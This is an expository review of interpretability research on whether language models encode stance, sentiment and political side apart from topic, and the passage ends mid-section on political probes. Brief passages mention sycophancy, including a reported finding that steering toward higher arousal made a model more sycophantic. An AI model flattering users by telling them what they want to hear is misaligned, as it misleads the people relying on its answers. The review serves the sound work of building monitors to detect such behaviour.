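# Whether language models represent stance and attitude separately from subject matter

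## What stance is, and how to test whether a model represents it apart from topic

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and everything it writes next depends on them. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in these activations correspond to which properties of a text. One such property is stance, the attitude a speaker takes to a claim or an object, such as support, opposition, neutrality, irony or deference to someone else.

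Stance is always about some topic, which makes it hard to isolate. Speeches for and against vaccination share most of their vocabulary, while a speech for vaccination and a speech for higher taxes share little except that both speakers favour something. So a researcher who finds a pattern in a model's activations that seems to track support may have found one that tracks vaccines instead. This matters when monitoring a model for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because a monitor that responds to political subject matter would flag the wrong conversations.

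### Topic, stance, polarity and attitude holder

The topic of a text is what it is about. Stance needs a target within or near that topic, though the text may never name it. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up, from which a reader can infer that the tweet's author is against Donald Trump. Polarity is whether the wording, or the event it describes, is positive or negative, regardless of what the speaker thinks of the target. The attitude holder is the person or character whose stance the text expresses. Five sentences about a city's tax on sugary drinks show how these can vary independently.

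| Sentence | Stance toward the tax | Polarity of the wording | Attitude holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sugar tax hurts, and the city was right to pass it." | for | mixed | the author |
| "The sugar tax is a waste of money." | against | negative | the author |
| "Wonderful, another tax. Just what the corner shops needed." | against, through irony | positive | the author |
| "The mayor called the sugar tax a triumph." | for | positive | the mayor |
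| "You're right, the sugar tax was a mistake." | against | mixed | the assistant character, siding with the user |

The assistant character is the persona a chatbot adopts when it answers a user. Its sentence expresses two stances, opposition to the tax and agreement with a person. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2020) defines stance using the linguist John Du Bois's "stance triangle", in which a speaker evaluates an object, takes up a position and aligns with other people. "You're right" expresses the alignment, and it can precede any opinion on any topic.

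The mayor's sentence also causes a more practical problem. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to count a tweet as favourable even if it only repeated someone else's favourable view. Such labels don't train a classifier to distinguish an author's own views from those the author quotes.

Sentiment polarity often differs from stance. Aldayel and Magdy compared sentiment and stance labels on 4,063 tweets about five contested subjects, including atheism and abortion. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had positive sentiment, and the association between sentiment and stance was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the two "orthogonal", but that may be too strong as a general rule, because people arguing on Twitter tend to sound negative whichever side they are on.

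### How researchers look for a property in activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far:

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₗ

Here e is the starting vector, o₁ to oₗ are the outputs of layers 1 to l, and h is the activation at layer l. The activation has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

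A direction in that space is a line along which some property seems to vary, for example from support to opposition. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), this involves collecting a set of texts D₊ with the property and a set D₋ without it, averaging the activations a(p) of each set, and subtracting one average from the other.

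u = (average of a(p) over D₊) − (average of a(p) over D₋)

To score a new text, the researcher takes the dot product of its activation and u by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the products. A high score means the text lies toward the D₊ end.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation vector h and classifies the example as positive if the result is above zero. Training finds the weights w and offset b that best separate the labelled examples. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

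Steering turns a direction into an intervention. While the model runs, the experimenter adds the direction, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

If v really governs support, the text that comes out should become more supportive.

High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe may be detecting things that usually accompany its target. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) showed this on an image network. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe, collected pictures without the object that the probe had wrongly flagged, and then trained a new probe to detect those mistakes. The new "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any pictures of horses. The new probes still averaged 74% accuracy at finding the real objects, against 81% for the ordinary ones and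 50% for guessing. Presumably, much of what the ordinary probes had learned was the scenery around the objects. A stance probe could rely on topic in the same way.

### How topic leaks into a stance direction

Suppose a model's activations had just two coordinates. The first encodes topic, with +3 for texts about vaccines and −3 for texts about taxes. The second encodes stance, with +1 for support and −1 for criticism. The model represents stance separately from topic, but the two are correlated in the researcher's dataset, where 80% of the supportive texts but only 20% of the critical ones are about vaccines.

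The supportive texts then average 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 on topic and +1 on stance. The critical texts average −1.8 and −1. Subtracting the critical averages from the supportive ones gives a "stance direction" of (3.6, 2), which points more toward vaccines than toward support. If both groups had equal shares of each topic, their topic averages would be zero and the direction would be (0, 2).

| Text | Position (topic, stance) | Score with skewed data, (3.6, 2) | Score with balanced data, (0, 2) |
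|---|---|---|---|
| Supports vaccines | (3, 1) | 12.8 | 2 |
| Criticises vaccines | (3, −1) | 8.8 | −2 |
| Supports taxes | (−3, 1) | −8.8 | 2 |
| Criticises taxes | (−3, −1) | −12.8 | −2 |

On the skewed direction, a critic of vaccines scores as far more supportive than a supporter of taxes. The researcher might never notice, because the direction still works well on fresh texts with the same 80/20 mix. It misranks a pair of those texts only when the supporter writes about taxes and the critic about vaccines, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.96. On texts with balanced topics, the AUROC drops to 0.75. If the mix is reversed, with most critics writing about vaccines, it falls to 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

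Steering has the same problem. Adding (3.6, 2) to a text that criticises taxes moves it from (−3, −1) to (0.6, 1). The text now expresses support, but its subject is closer to vaccines than to taxes.

Something similar happens in real models. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, took ten concepts from a steering benchmark, grouped the example texts into five topic clusters, and built one dataset with natural topic proportions and another with about 90% of examples from a single cluster. They compared each steering direction with the topic direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a direction computed from averages on the skewed data, the cosine with topic was 0.849, close to the 0.87 in the two-axis example. The direction's steering score fell by 46%,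 from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. The experiment measures how much topic can leak into a direction, but it used general concepts and did not test stance.

Xenos and colleagues also tested two repairs. If the topic direction t (at length 1) is known, one can subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v − t(t·v)

That brought the score back to 0.583. Their own method, which needs no topic labels, keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. It scored 0.543, with a cosine to topic of 0.071. In the two-axis example, subtraction turns (3.6, 2) into (0, 2), the same result as balancing. But this works only because the two axes are at right angles. If the support direction pointed slightly toward the vaccine side, subtracting the topic would also remove some of the stance.

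Features other than topic can also leak into a stance direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction built from a finite set of contrasting examples may pick up whatever else co-occurs in them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the answer word leaked in. The models had to say whether one sentence contradicts another. They succeeded on contradictions when they output "contradiction" and failed when they output "entailment", so a vector built from successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one label. A stance experiment in which every supportive example ends in "yes" has the same flaw.

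### Four meanings of "separately"

Researchers who say that a model represents stance separately from topic can mean any of four things, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The least demanding test is whether stance remains readable when topic is matched. The experimenter compares texts for and against the same thing, ideally in minimal pairs that are identical except for the part that decides the label, such as "the city was right to pass it" and "the city was wrong to pass it". If a probe can tell these apart, topic cannot be the explanation, but polarity can, because "right" and "wrong" also differ in polarity. A direction can also pass this test while mixing stance with topic. The skewed direction above consists mostly of topic, yet it ranks supporters over critics without error inside each topic (12.8 against 8.8 for vaccines, −8.8 against −12.8 for taxes).

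A model could also pass by representing stance along a different axis for each topic, with one for vaccines and an unrelated one for taxes. Researchers can rule this out by training a probe on some topics and testing it on others. It is better to pool the test topics, because scoring them one at a time hides the kind of offset that spoiled the example. This test can't separate stance from things that accompany it on every topic, such as cheerful words, the answer "yes" and, for factual claims, truth. If most of the supportive texts support true claims, a probe for truth will transfer just as well as a probe for stance.

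Stance and topic can also be separate geometrically, meaning that they lie along different directions. This is easy to measure but also easy to read too much into, because most pairs of concepts point in different directions anyway. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm, but the median across all the other concepts was 0.163. A cosine of 0.1 between stance and topic would therefore be unremarkable. A high cosine doesn't prove that two concepts are the same either, since even the nearest neighbours differed by more than twice the estimated noise.

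Some concepts take up several directions, so researchers compare whole subspaces. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) found an overlap of about 0.19 between the ten main directions for sentiment and the ten for political leaning, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). This is low but far above chance, since two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.0025. Geometric evidence is weak by itself and most useful when it supplements successful transfer.

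The most demanding claim is that stance and topic can each be changed without affecting the other. Steering along a stance direction should turn criticism into support without changing the subject, and steering along a topic direction should change the subject but not the attitude. This claim is the most demanding because steering tests what the model's own output depends on, while a probe shows only what an outside classifier can extract.

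A model probably cannot represent stance and topic with perfect independence. The case for steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) summarises as the assumption that concepts correspond to directions and that concepts which do not interfere logically can be at right angles. The same paper points out that three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so changing one must affect another. A model with more concepts than dimensions has this problem throughout.

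*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically distinct vectors change a model's behaviour in the same way. A vector that makes text more supportive can therefore be used to control support, but showing that the model represents support there requires the reading tests to agree as well.

### What stance detection found across topics

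Researchers built classifiers to label stance well before anyone looked for it in activations, and they soon had to deal with its dependence on topic. Mohammad and colleagues used more than 4,000 tweets about five targets and trained a separate classifier for each target, because they did not expect the words that signal stance toward one target to signal it toward another. A single classifier trained on all five targets did worse.

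They also tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. A system given the correct human sentiment label for every tweet, and the best possible rule for converting it to stance, had an average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.53. A simple classifier based on sequences of words and letters scored 0.58. With an added feature marking whether the tweet named the target, that classifier scored 0.63 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target, but only 0.38 on tweets that expressed one about something else.

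Five targets are too few to test transfer properly. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, built a dataset called VAST from comments on New York Times debates, with 600 test topics that never appear in training. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.67 on those topics. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 0.66 when it processed the comment and the topic together and 0.45 when it processed them separately.

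Stance is a relation between a text and a target, so a model that summarises the text before it is given the target often discards information needed to identify the stance.

Accuracy was lowest on comments that take different sides on different topics, where the best model scored 0.55, compared with 0.73 on the rest. Its accuracy was three points lower on sarcastic comments and barely lower on those containing quotations. Allaway and McKeown then swapped sentiment words for near-synonyms of the opposite polarity. Scores moved by one to seven points, mostly in the direction expected of a classifier that associates negative words with opposition. In the test set, 80% of the supportive comments had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of the critical ones had more negative than positive, so a classifier relying on word sentiment would do well on supportive comments but often misjudge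 critical ones.

Averages over many topics can hide large differences between them. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) repeated an earlier experiment that trained BERT on seven debate topics and tested it on an eighth. It reproduced the average F1 of about 0.62, but scores ranged from 0.69 on cloning to 0.53 on abortion and gun control. These scores overstate how well the model distinguishes support from opposition, because they include a third class, sentences with no argument, on which it scored around 0.80. Its average F1 on the other two classes was roughly 0.53. On abortion, the model labelled 44% of the supportive sentences as opposed and only 33% correctly.

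Reuver and colleagues attribute this to people arguing differently about different topics. "Innocents will die" is an argument for gun control but against abortion. When they listed the words that best separated the two sides on abortion, they saw no apparent overlap with the words that separated the two sides across all eight topics. They suggest that BERT relied more on topic-specific features than on general signs of argument, which is close to the case described above in which each topic has its own axis.

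Later systems improved by treating topic and stance differently. In *TATA*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained one component to group texts by topic and another to group them by stance regardless of topic. Combining the two gave an F1 of 0.77 on VAST's unseen topics, up from 0.72 for the best earlier system. This shows that a system can be trained to separate stance from topic and that doing so helps, but not whether ordinary language models separate them without such training.

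Large language models can label stance from instructions alone, and they do well when the stance is direct. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, rated tweets on seven sources of difficulty, including sarcasm, an unnamed target and a gap between polarity and stance. GPT-4o-mini was right on about 86% of fairly easy tweets, 42% of those in the middle of the scale and 38% of those near the hardest end. As difficulty rose, its mistakes shifted from labelling tweets as opposed when they were not to labelling them as having no stance when they did. The same shift appeared in all four models tested, though it began at a different level of difficulty in the stronger ones. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do.

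*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) still lists unseen topics as an important challenge for stance detectors. Sentiment can also cause errors. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies that used large language models to detect stance, and one found that sentiment distorts the models' judgments. That study's remedy was to have a model rewrite sentences with a different sentiment but the same stance, and to train a correcting network on the results.

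## Positive and negative sentiment with the event held fixed

Sentiment is easier to study inside a model than stance, because changing a word or two can turn a positive film review negative. In several experiments, researchers have looked for a single direction in activation space that runs from negative to positive sentiment. How much these experiments can show about stance depends on what else differs between the positive and negative texts.

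### One direction for film reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They filled a template ("I thought this movie was …, I … it") with positive or negative words, recorded the activations at the adjective, and computed the direction in five ways, including the difference of means and a linear probe. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction.

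The direction reflects context as well as individual words. In 27 examples with negation, such as "You never fail", 78% to 100% of the activations on the negated word (depending on the method) switched sides between the first layer and the tenth.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model depends on the direction by ablating it, which means removing the part of each activation that lies along it. They used one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

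This ablation used a direction optimised to influence the model's output. The plain difference of means had a weaker effect. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping the component along the optimised direction between a positive phrase and a negative one reversed the model's prediction 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means.

The model represented much of the sentiment at tokens that express none, such as commas. Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total effect. In short stories where one character loves parties and another hates them, swapping the activations at the commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 37%, about as much as swapping those at the phrases before the commas (38%). The model also copied the information to where the character's name appeared again. A probe for attitude may therefore work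 better on the punctuation after an opinion than on the opinion itself.

The reviews are all about films, so topic cannot explain the result on them. But in a film review, positive wording, a good film and an approving reviewer nearly always go together, so the direction could track any of the three. Tigges and colleagues also could not tell whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several directions that the model uses for different tasks.

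### One event in sixteen versions

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, addressed that doubt with more tightly controlled texts. They had GPT-4o invent 300 neutral events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one event, a restaurant changes its reservation times. In the good version, it tells everyone clearly, and in the bad version, its message is confusing and guests wait longer.

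GPT-4o then wrote eight texts about each event for each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). The full set passed the quality checks for 221 events, giving 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts. One human annotator checked a sample of 80 texts and found the tone or audience, the event and the outcome correct in all of them.

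The researchers ran the texts through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each event and each tone or audience, they computed a "sentiment delta":

Δ = h(good-outcome version) − h(bad-outcome version)

Both versions describe the same restaurant in the same tone, so subtracting one version's activations from the other's largely cancels whatever they encode about restaurants or formality. Adding up these deltas from 155 training events and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a shared sentiment direction, B. B is a difference-of-means direction, but topic can't affect it in the way the previous section described, because every event contributes equally to the positive and negative means.

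Du and colleagues tested B on 33 events not used to compute it. The average delta across these events had a cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with B, depending on the model, whether they averaged over tones or audiences, and how they summarised each text's activations. But B accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual delta, so subtracting that part left 83% to 91% of the delta's length.

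### Why both figures can be true

Averaging reconciles the two findings. If each delta consists of a shared part along B, with squared length 0.2, and a remainder perpendicular to B, with squared length 0.8, then a single delta has a cosine with B of √0.2, or about 0.45.

Now average n such deltas. The shared part is the same in all of them, so it survives in full. If the remainders point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the squared length of their average falls to 0.8/n. The cosine becomes:

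cos = √(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/n))

| Deltas averaged (n) | Squared length of the averaged remainder | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 33 | 0.024 | 0.94 |
| 132 | 0.006 | 0.985 |

The test set has 33 events in four tones, so each average includes 132 deltas. The four versions of an event describe the same outcome, so their remainders probably overlap, and the 132 deltas are then equivalent to between 33 and 132 independent ones. The measured cosines fall within the range those two counts imply. They show that the shared direction is stable across sets of events, but they don't measure how much of any single text it captures.

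A share of 17% is still large for one direction, since a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.02% on average. B could also rank the good version above the bad one in nearly every pair, because ranking a pair correctly only requires its delta to point slightly toward B.

Monitoring is harder than comparing paired texts, because a monitor scores each text without the other text in its pair. It has to compare the score with a fixed threshold, and differences in topic and tone between conversations no longer cancel out. The figures for B all measure differences within pairs, so they don't show how well a monitor using B would perform.

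### Tone and audience in the remainder

Du and colleagues tested whether the residuals, the parts of the deltas that B leaves unexplained, are just noise. They averaged the training residuals for each tone and assigned each test residual to the tone with the nearest average. As a baseline, they repeated this with the tone labels shuffled among the four versions of each event. Accuracy with the true labels exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled runs by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone, and by 5 to 33 for audience. So the difference between good and bad news takes a somewhat different form in formal texts than in casual ones, consistently across events.

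These margins measure how well tone can be read from the residual, not how much of the residual is tone. Much of the rest of the residual is presumably specific to the event, since the differences between a confusing message and a clear one are not the same as those between a disorganised report and a tidy one.

Two dimensions carry 92% to 95% of the variation between the four tone averages, which span at most three dimensions once centred. Erasing all three dimensions from the test deltas left 46% to 54% of the tone signal. Erasing three random dimensions left all of it, and erasing three computed from shuffled labels left 97% to 98%. Results for audience were similar, with 54% to 64% of the signal remaining. The researchers measured the signal in the altered activations but did not check whether the erasure changed what the model wrote.

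The researchers tested the model's behaviour separately, on Llama. They prompted it to write one sentence in a given tone about an event and its outcome. While it wrote, they added a direction for a different tone, after removing any component along B. GPT-4o then compared the result blind with outputs from four control conditions: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. It judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the rate was 93.6%. The outcome stayed as requested in 150 of 152 sentences.

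Tone can therefore change while the outcome stays the same, which is half of the most demanding test of separateness. But the prompt stated the outcome, so a less precise intervention might also have preserved it. The opposite test would have revealed more about sentiment, but Du and colleagues did not run it. That test would add B to turn good news into bad without changing the event or tone.

### A good outcome is not an approving author

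The design rules out topic and tone as explanations for B, because both match within each pair. Truth is an unlikely explanation, because the events are invented and neither outcome is truer than the other. B also can't be the model's preference for answering "yes", because the model received only the text and no question.

The outcome, however, changes along with the polarity. One restaurant tells everyone about the new time and the other fails to, so part of the content differs. A model that represented only how things turned out for the guests, and not anyone's opinion, could produce the same B.

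Authors usually approve of good outcomes, so B probably correlates with approval in ordinary text. The two differ when something bad happens to a thing the author dislikes. In *An Account of Opinion Implicatures*, Wiebe and Deng (2014) classify events as good or bad for the object they affect, and give rules for inferring a person's attitude to the object from that person's attitude to the event. For example, a reader can infer from "people are happy because Chavez has fallen" that these people are against Chavez, because they welcome something that harmed him.

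| Sentence | Effect on the object | Author's attitude to the event | Author's attitude to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thankfully, the council saved the library." | good | for | for |
| "Regrettably, the council saved the casino." | good | against | against |
| "Thankfully, the council closed the casino." | bad | for | against |
| "Regrettably, the council closed the library." | bad | against | for |

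Wiebe and Deng treat these as default inferences that context can cancel. If "good" and "for" count as +1 and "bad" and "against" as −1, the last column is the product of the two before it. No weighted sum of two signs equals their product in all four cases. So even if a model had one direction for the effect on the object and another for the author's attitude to the event, a linear probe could not obtain the author's stance toward the library by adding them. The probe would succeed only if the model had already computed that stance and represented it along another direction.

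Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tried to separate valence (how positive or negative something is) from topic and met the same limit. He gave three small models 100 sets of prompts about academic, career and personal news, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one set, the user had been accepted into a PhD programme, rejected from it, or sent an email about it. He scored how strongly each model favoured "congratulations" over words such as "sorry" as its next word. Relative to the neutral version, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69%, 80% and 85% of the sets for the three models. He takes this as ruling out topic detection.

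Topic alone cannot produce opposite responses, but a word such as "rejected" can. The combined test also adds little to the separate ones, because for all three models the combined score is almost exactly the product of the two separate scores. The smallest model, for example, responded correctly to 79% of the good news and 88% of the bad, and 0.79 × 0.88 is 0.70, almost exactly its combined score. As with the restaurant, acceptance and rejection are different events rather than different attitudes to one event.

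A pair that varied only the author's attitude would keep the outcome and change the verdict. "The restaurant moved Monday's bookings and guests waited an hour. It was right to move them" could be paired with the same text ending "It was wrong to move them." As in the earlier sugar-tax pair, "right" and "wrong" still differ in polarity. A second switch removes that problem:

"The restaurant moved Monday's bookings, and guests [waited an hour / sat down at once]. The people who [defended / attacked] the move were [right / wrong]."

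| Critics or defenders | Verdict on them | Author's stance toward the move |
|---|---|---|
| defended | right | for |
| defended | wrong | against |
| attacked | right | against |
| attacked | wrong | for |

Using both outcomes gives eight texts per event. Each outcome and each of the four switching words appears equally often in supportive and critical texts, so a probe that relied on any one of them would score 50%. The texts would also test B directly. If B ranked supportive texts above critical ones when the outcome was the same, it would be tracking something about the author. If it only ranked the prompt seating above the long wait, it would be tracking whether the news was good or bad.

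### Whether one axis is enough

Work on emotion in language models suggests that a single axis doesn't fully capture even feeling. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and their arousal, from calm to excited. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 27 emotions from labelled Reddit comments and looked for the axis along which these directions varied most. In Llama 3.1-8B, that axis correlated with valence at 0.89. No single axis of this kind correlated with arousal above 0.54, though a combination of several reached 0.87.

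Arousal matters for monitoring because steering the model toward higher arousal made it sycophantic more often, while steering it toward lower arousal had the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because words typical of complying and refusing, such as "sure" and "sorry", differ in valence and arousal, so steering changes how likely the model is to use them. A direction may therefore control sycophancy without representing agreement.

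In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) mapped emotions by how easily probes could tell them apart in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The emotions formed a V, with neutral comments at the point, positive ones along one arm and negative ones along the other. This layout matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. In this layout, strong feelings of either kind share something that neutral texts lack. If stance works similarly, a monitor may need to measure whether a text takes a side separately from which side it takes.

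Only 16 of the 42 Gemma layers had a clearly dominant first axis, and the variation was spread over about 17 dimensions. The figure of 17 may reflect the method more than the model, because Choi and Weber used the probes' accuracy as the distance between two emotions. In Gemma the average accuracy was above 90% in every layer, so the 20 emotions were almost equally far apart, and 20 equidistant points always spread evenly over 19 dimensions. The comments also came from different conversations, so some of the separation between emotions such as gratitude and anger could be due to topic. The curvature was modest, and Choi and Weber conclude that straight directions remain a good approximation.

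The valence axis can also change from layer to layer. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used stories about 171 emotions to find an axis whose correlation with human valence ratings peaked at 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. An earlier study had reported 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Gemma the correlation peaked before the middle of the network and then fell sharply, while in Apertus it was near zero until about halfway. The valence directions from different layers often had little in common, so a direction learned at one layer may not work at another.

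*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) extracted a valence axis from 14 language models and found that it carries sentiment, as do other directions.

Mixed feelings are a problem for any single sentiment score. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026) tested a system that predicts whether a tweet is positive or negative from its emotion labels. Tweets with both positive and negative emotions made up 9.0% of those with a clear overall polarity but 54.8% of the system's polarity errors. The paper's example is "I'm furious about the delay, but thrilled we made it home." The study concerns labels rather than activations, but a valence axis could fail in the same way by giving this sentence the same middling score as one with no feeling. Concessions such as "the sugar tax hurts, and the city was right to pass it" are also mixed, although their stance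 is clear.

Valence may also be hard to distinguish from a model's own agreement. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal. Scores on the main axis of variation in a middle layer correlated at 0.89 with the model's choices, at 0.96 with scores on an axis for good and bad words, and at 0.995 with scores on an axis for true and false statements about alphabetical order. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model uses one axis for both what is good and what is true.

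The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because true and false statements form two groups, and any two axes that separate the groups well will give highly correlated scores, even if the axes point in quite different directions. The steering results are stronger evidence. Pushing activations along the axis changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". It also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines.

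All of these tasks except the neutral word choice require a favourable or unfavourable verdict, so the axis might represent the verdict the model is about to give. Researchers who ask a model for its position can test this by wording half the questions so that a supporter has to answer "no" or "false".

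## Left and right political positions across topics

Political texts are closer than film reviews to what a stance monitor would have to read. Their authors take sides on contested topics, and the same two sides recur across topics. If a model represents the left's positions on guns and taxes in the same way, that representation cannot be only about guns or taxes. Several research groups have found representations shared across topics. They distinguish left from right, though, which is different from distinguishing support from opposition, because each side supports some policies and opposes others.

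### Neurons shared by six topics

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on one political topic, such as race, also shifts its answers on others, such as the economy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in individual neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and its activation is a single number.

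They used a dataset of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left answers and another on the right answers. They then ran both copies on the same text and scored every neuron by how much its activation differed between them:

S = √( sum over tokens of (a_right − a_left)² / number of tokens )

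For each topic, they kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. They call a neuron "general" if it was kept for all six topics, and "topic-specific" if it was kept for a topic but isn't general. In two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, about 4.35% of neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific. So about 87% of the neurons kept for any one topic were kept for all six. If the six selections had been independent, about one neuron in 64 million (0.05⁶) would have been general.

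This overlap is weaker evidence than it appears because the score doesn't account for how much a neuron normally varies. A neuron with large activations will tend to score high whenever two copies of a model differ at all. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on contrasting non-political texts would show how much of the overlap is political, but the study has no such control.

Squaring the difference also discards its sign. A neuron that is more active in the right-leaning copy on guns and less active in the right-leaning copy on immigration would still count as general, although it doesn't represent the right consistently.

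The left and right answers may differ in assertiveness as well as in politics. In one example, about whether the justice system treats Black people less fairly, the left answer says flatly that it does. The right answer says that unfair treatment may occur but that each case should be judged on its evidence. Some of the high-scoring neurons could be responding to how assertive the text is.

### Patching and freezing

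Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the neurons affect what a model writes. They ran a right-leaning copy of the model on a question, recorded the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserted them into the original model while it answered the same question. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as left (−1) or right (+1), and each topic's score was the average of these labels. The original Llama-3.1-8B leaned left on all six topics, with scores from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy.

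Patching the general neurons moved the model's answers to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic moved answers on that topic substantially and answers on the others only a little. The general neurons outnumber those for any one topic by nearly seven to one, which may account for some of their broader effect. The right-leaning copy was also processing the same question, so its activations could carry an argument specific to that question, such as one about guns or immigration. The experiment shows that the general neurons can transmit a shift to the right on many topics, but not that they transmit the same signal each time.

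Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on right-leaning answers again, this time freezing the general neurons so that training could not change their weights. They measured spillover as the typical change in score on the five topics that were not used for fine-tuning (the root mean square, on the scale from −1 to 1). The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Fine-tuning topic | Spillover, nothing frozen | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
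|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The paper reports that freezing reduced spillover by about 20%, which for this model matches the absolute drop of 0.21. In relative terms, spillover fell by a third in this model and by 35% to 40% in the other three. Freezing random neurons did not help, so the choice of neurons matters.

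Most of the spillover remained, however, and some of what had been removed returned when the researchers froze more neurons. Raising the cut-off from 5% to 25% increased average spillover in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.58. The researchers attribute this to separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger frozen set includes every neuron in the smaller one, so if spillover occurred mainly through those neurons, freezing more should not have increased it. Fine-tuning can apparently shift a model's politics through other neurons too.

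### Probes for a political side

Other researchers have looked for directions instead of neurons. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). The prompt contained little besides the politician's name. The researchers recorded the output of every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and trained a linear probe on each one to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which places lawmakers between −1 (liberal) and 1 (conservative) based on their votes.

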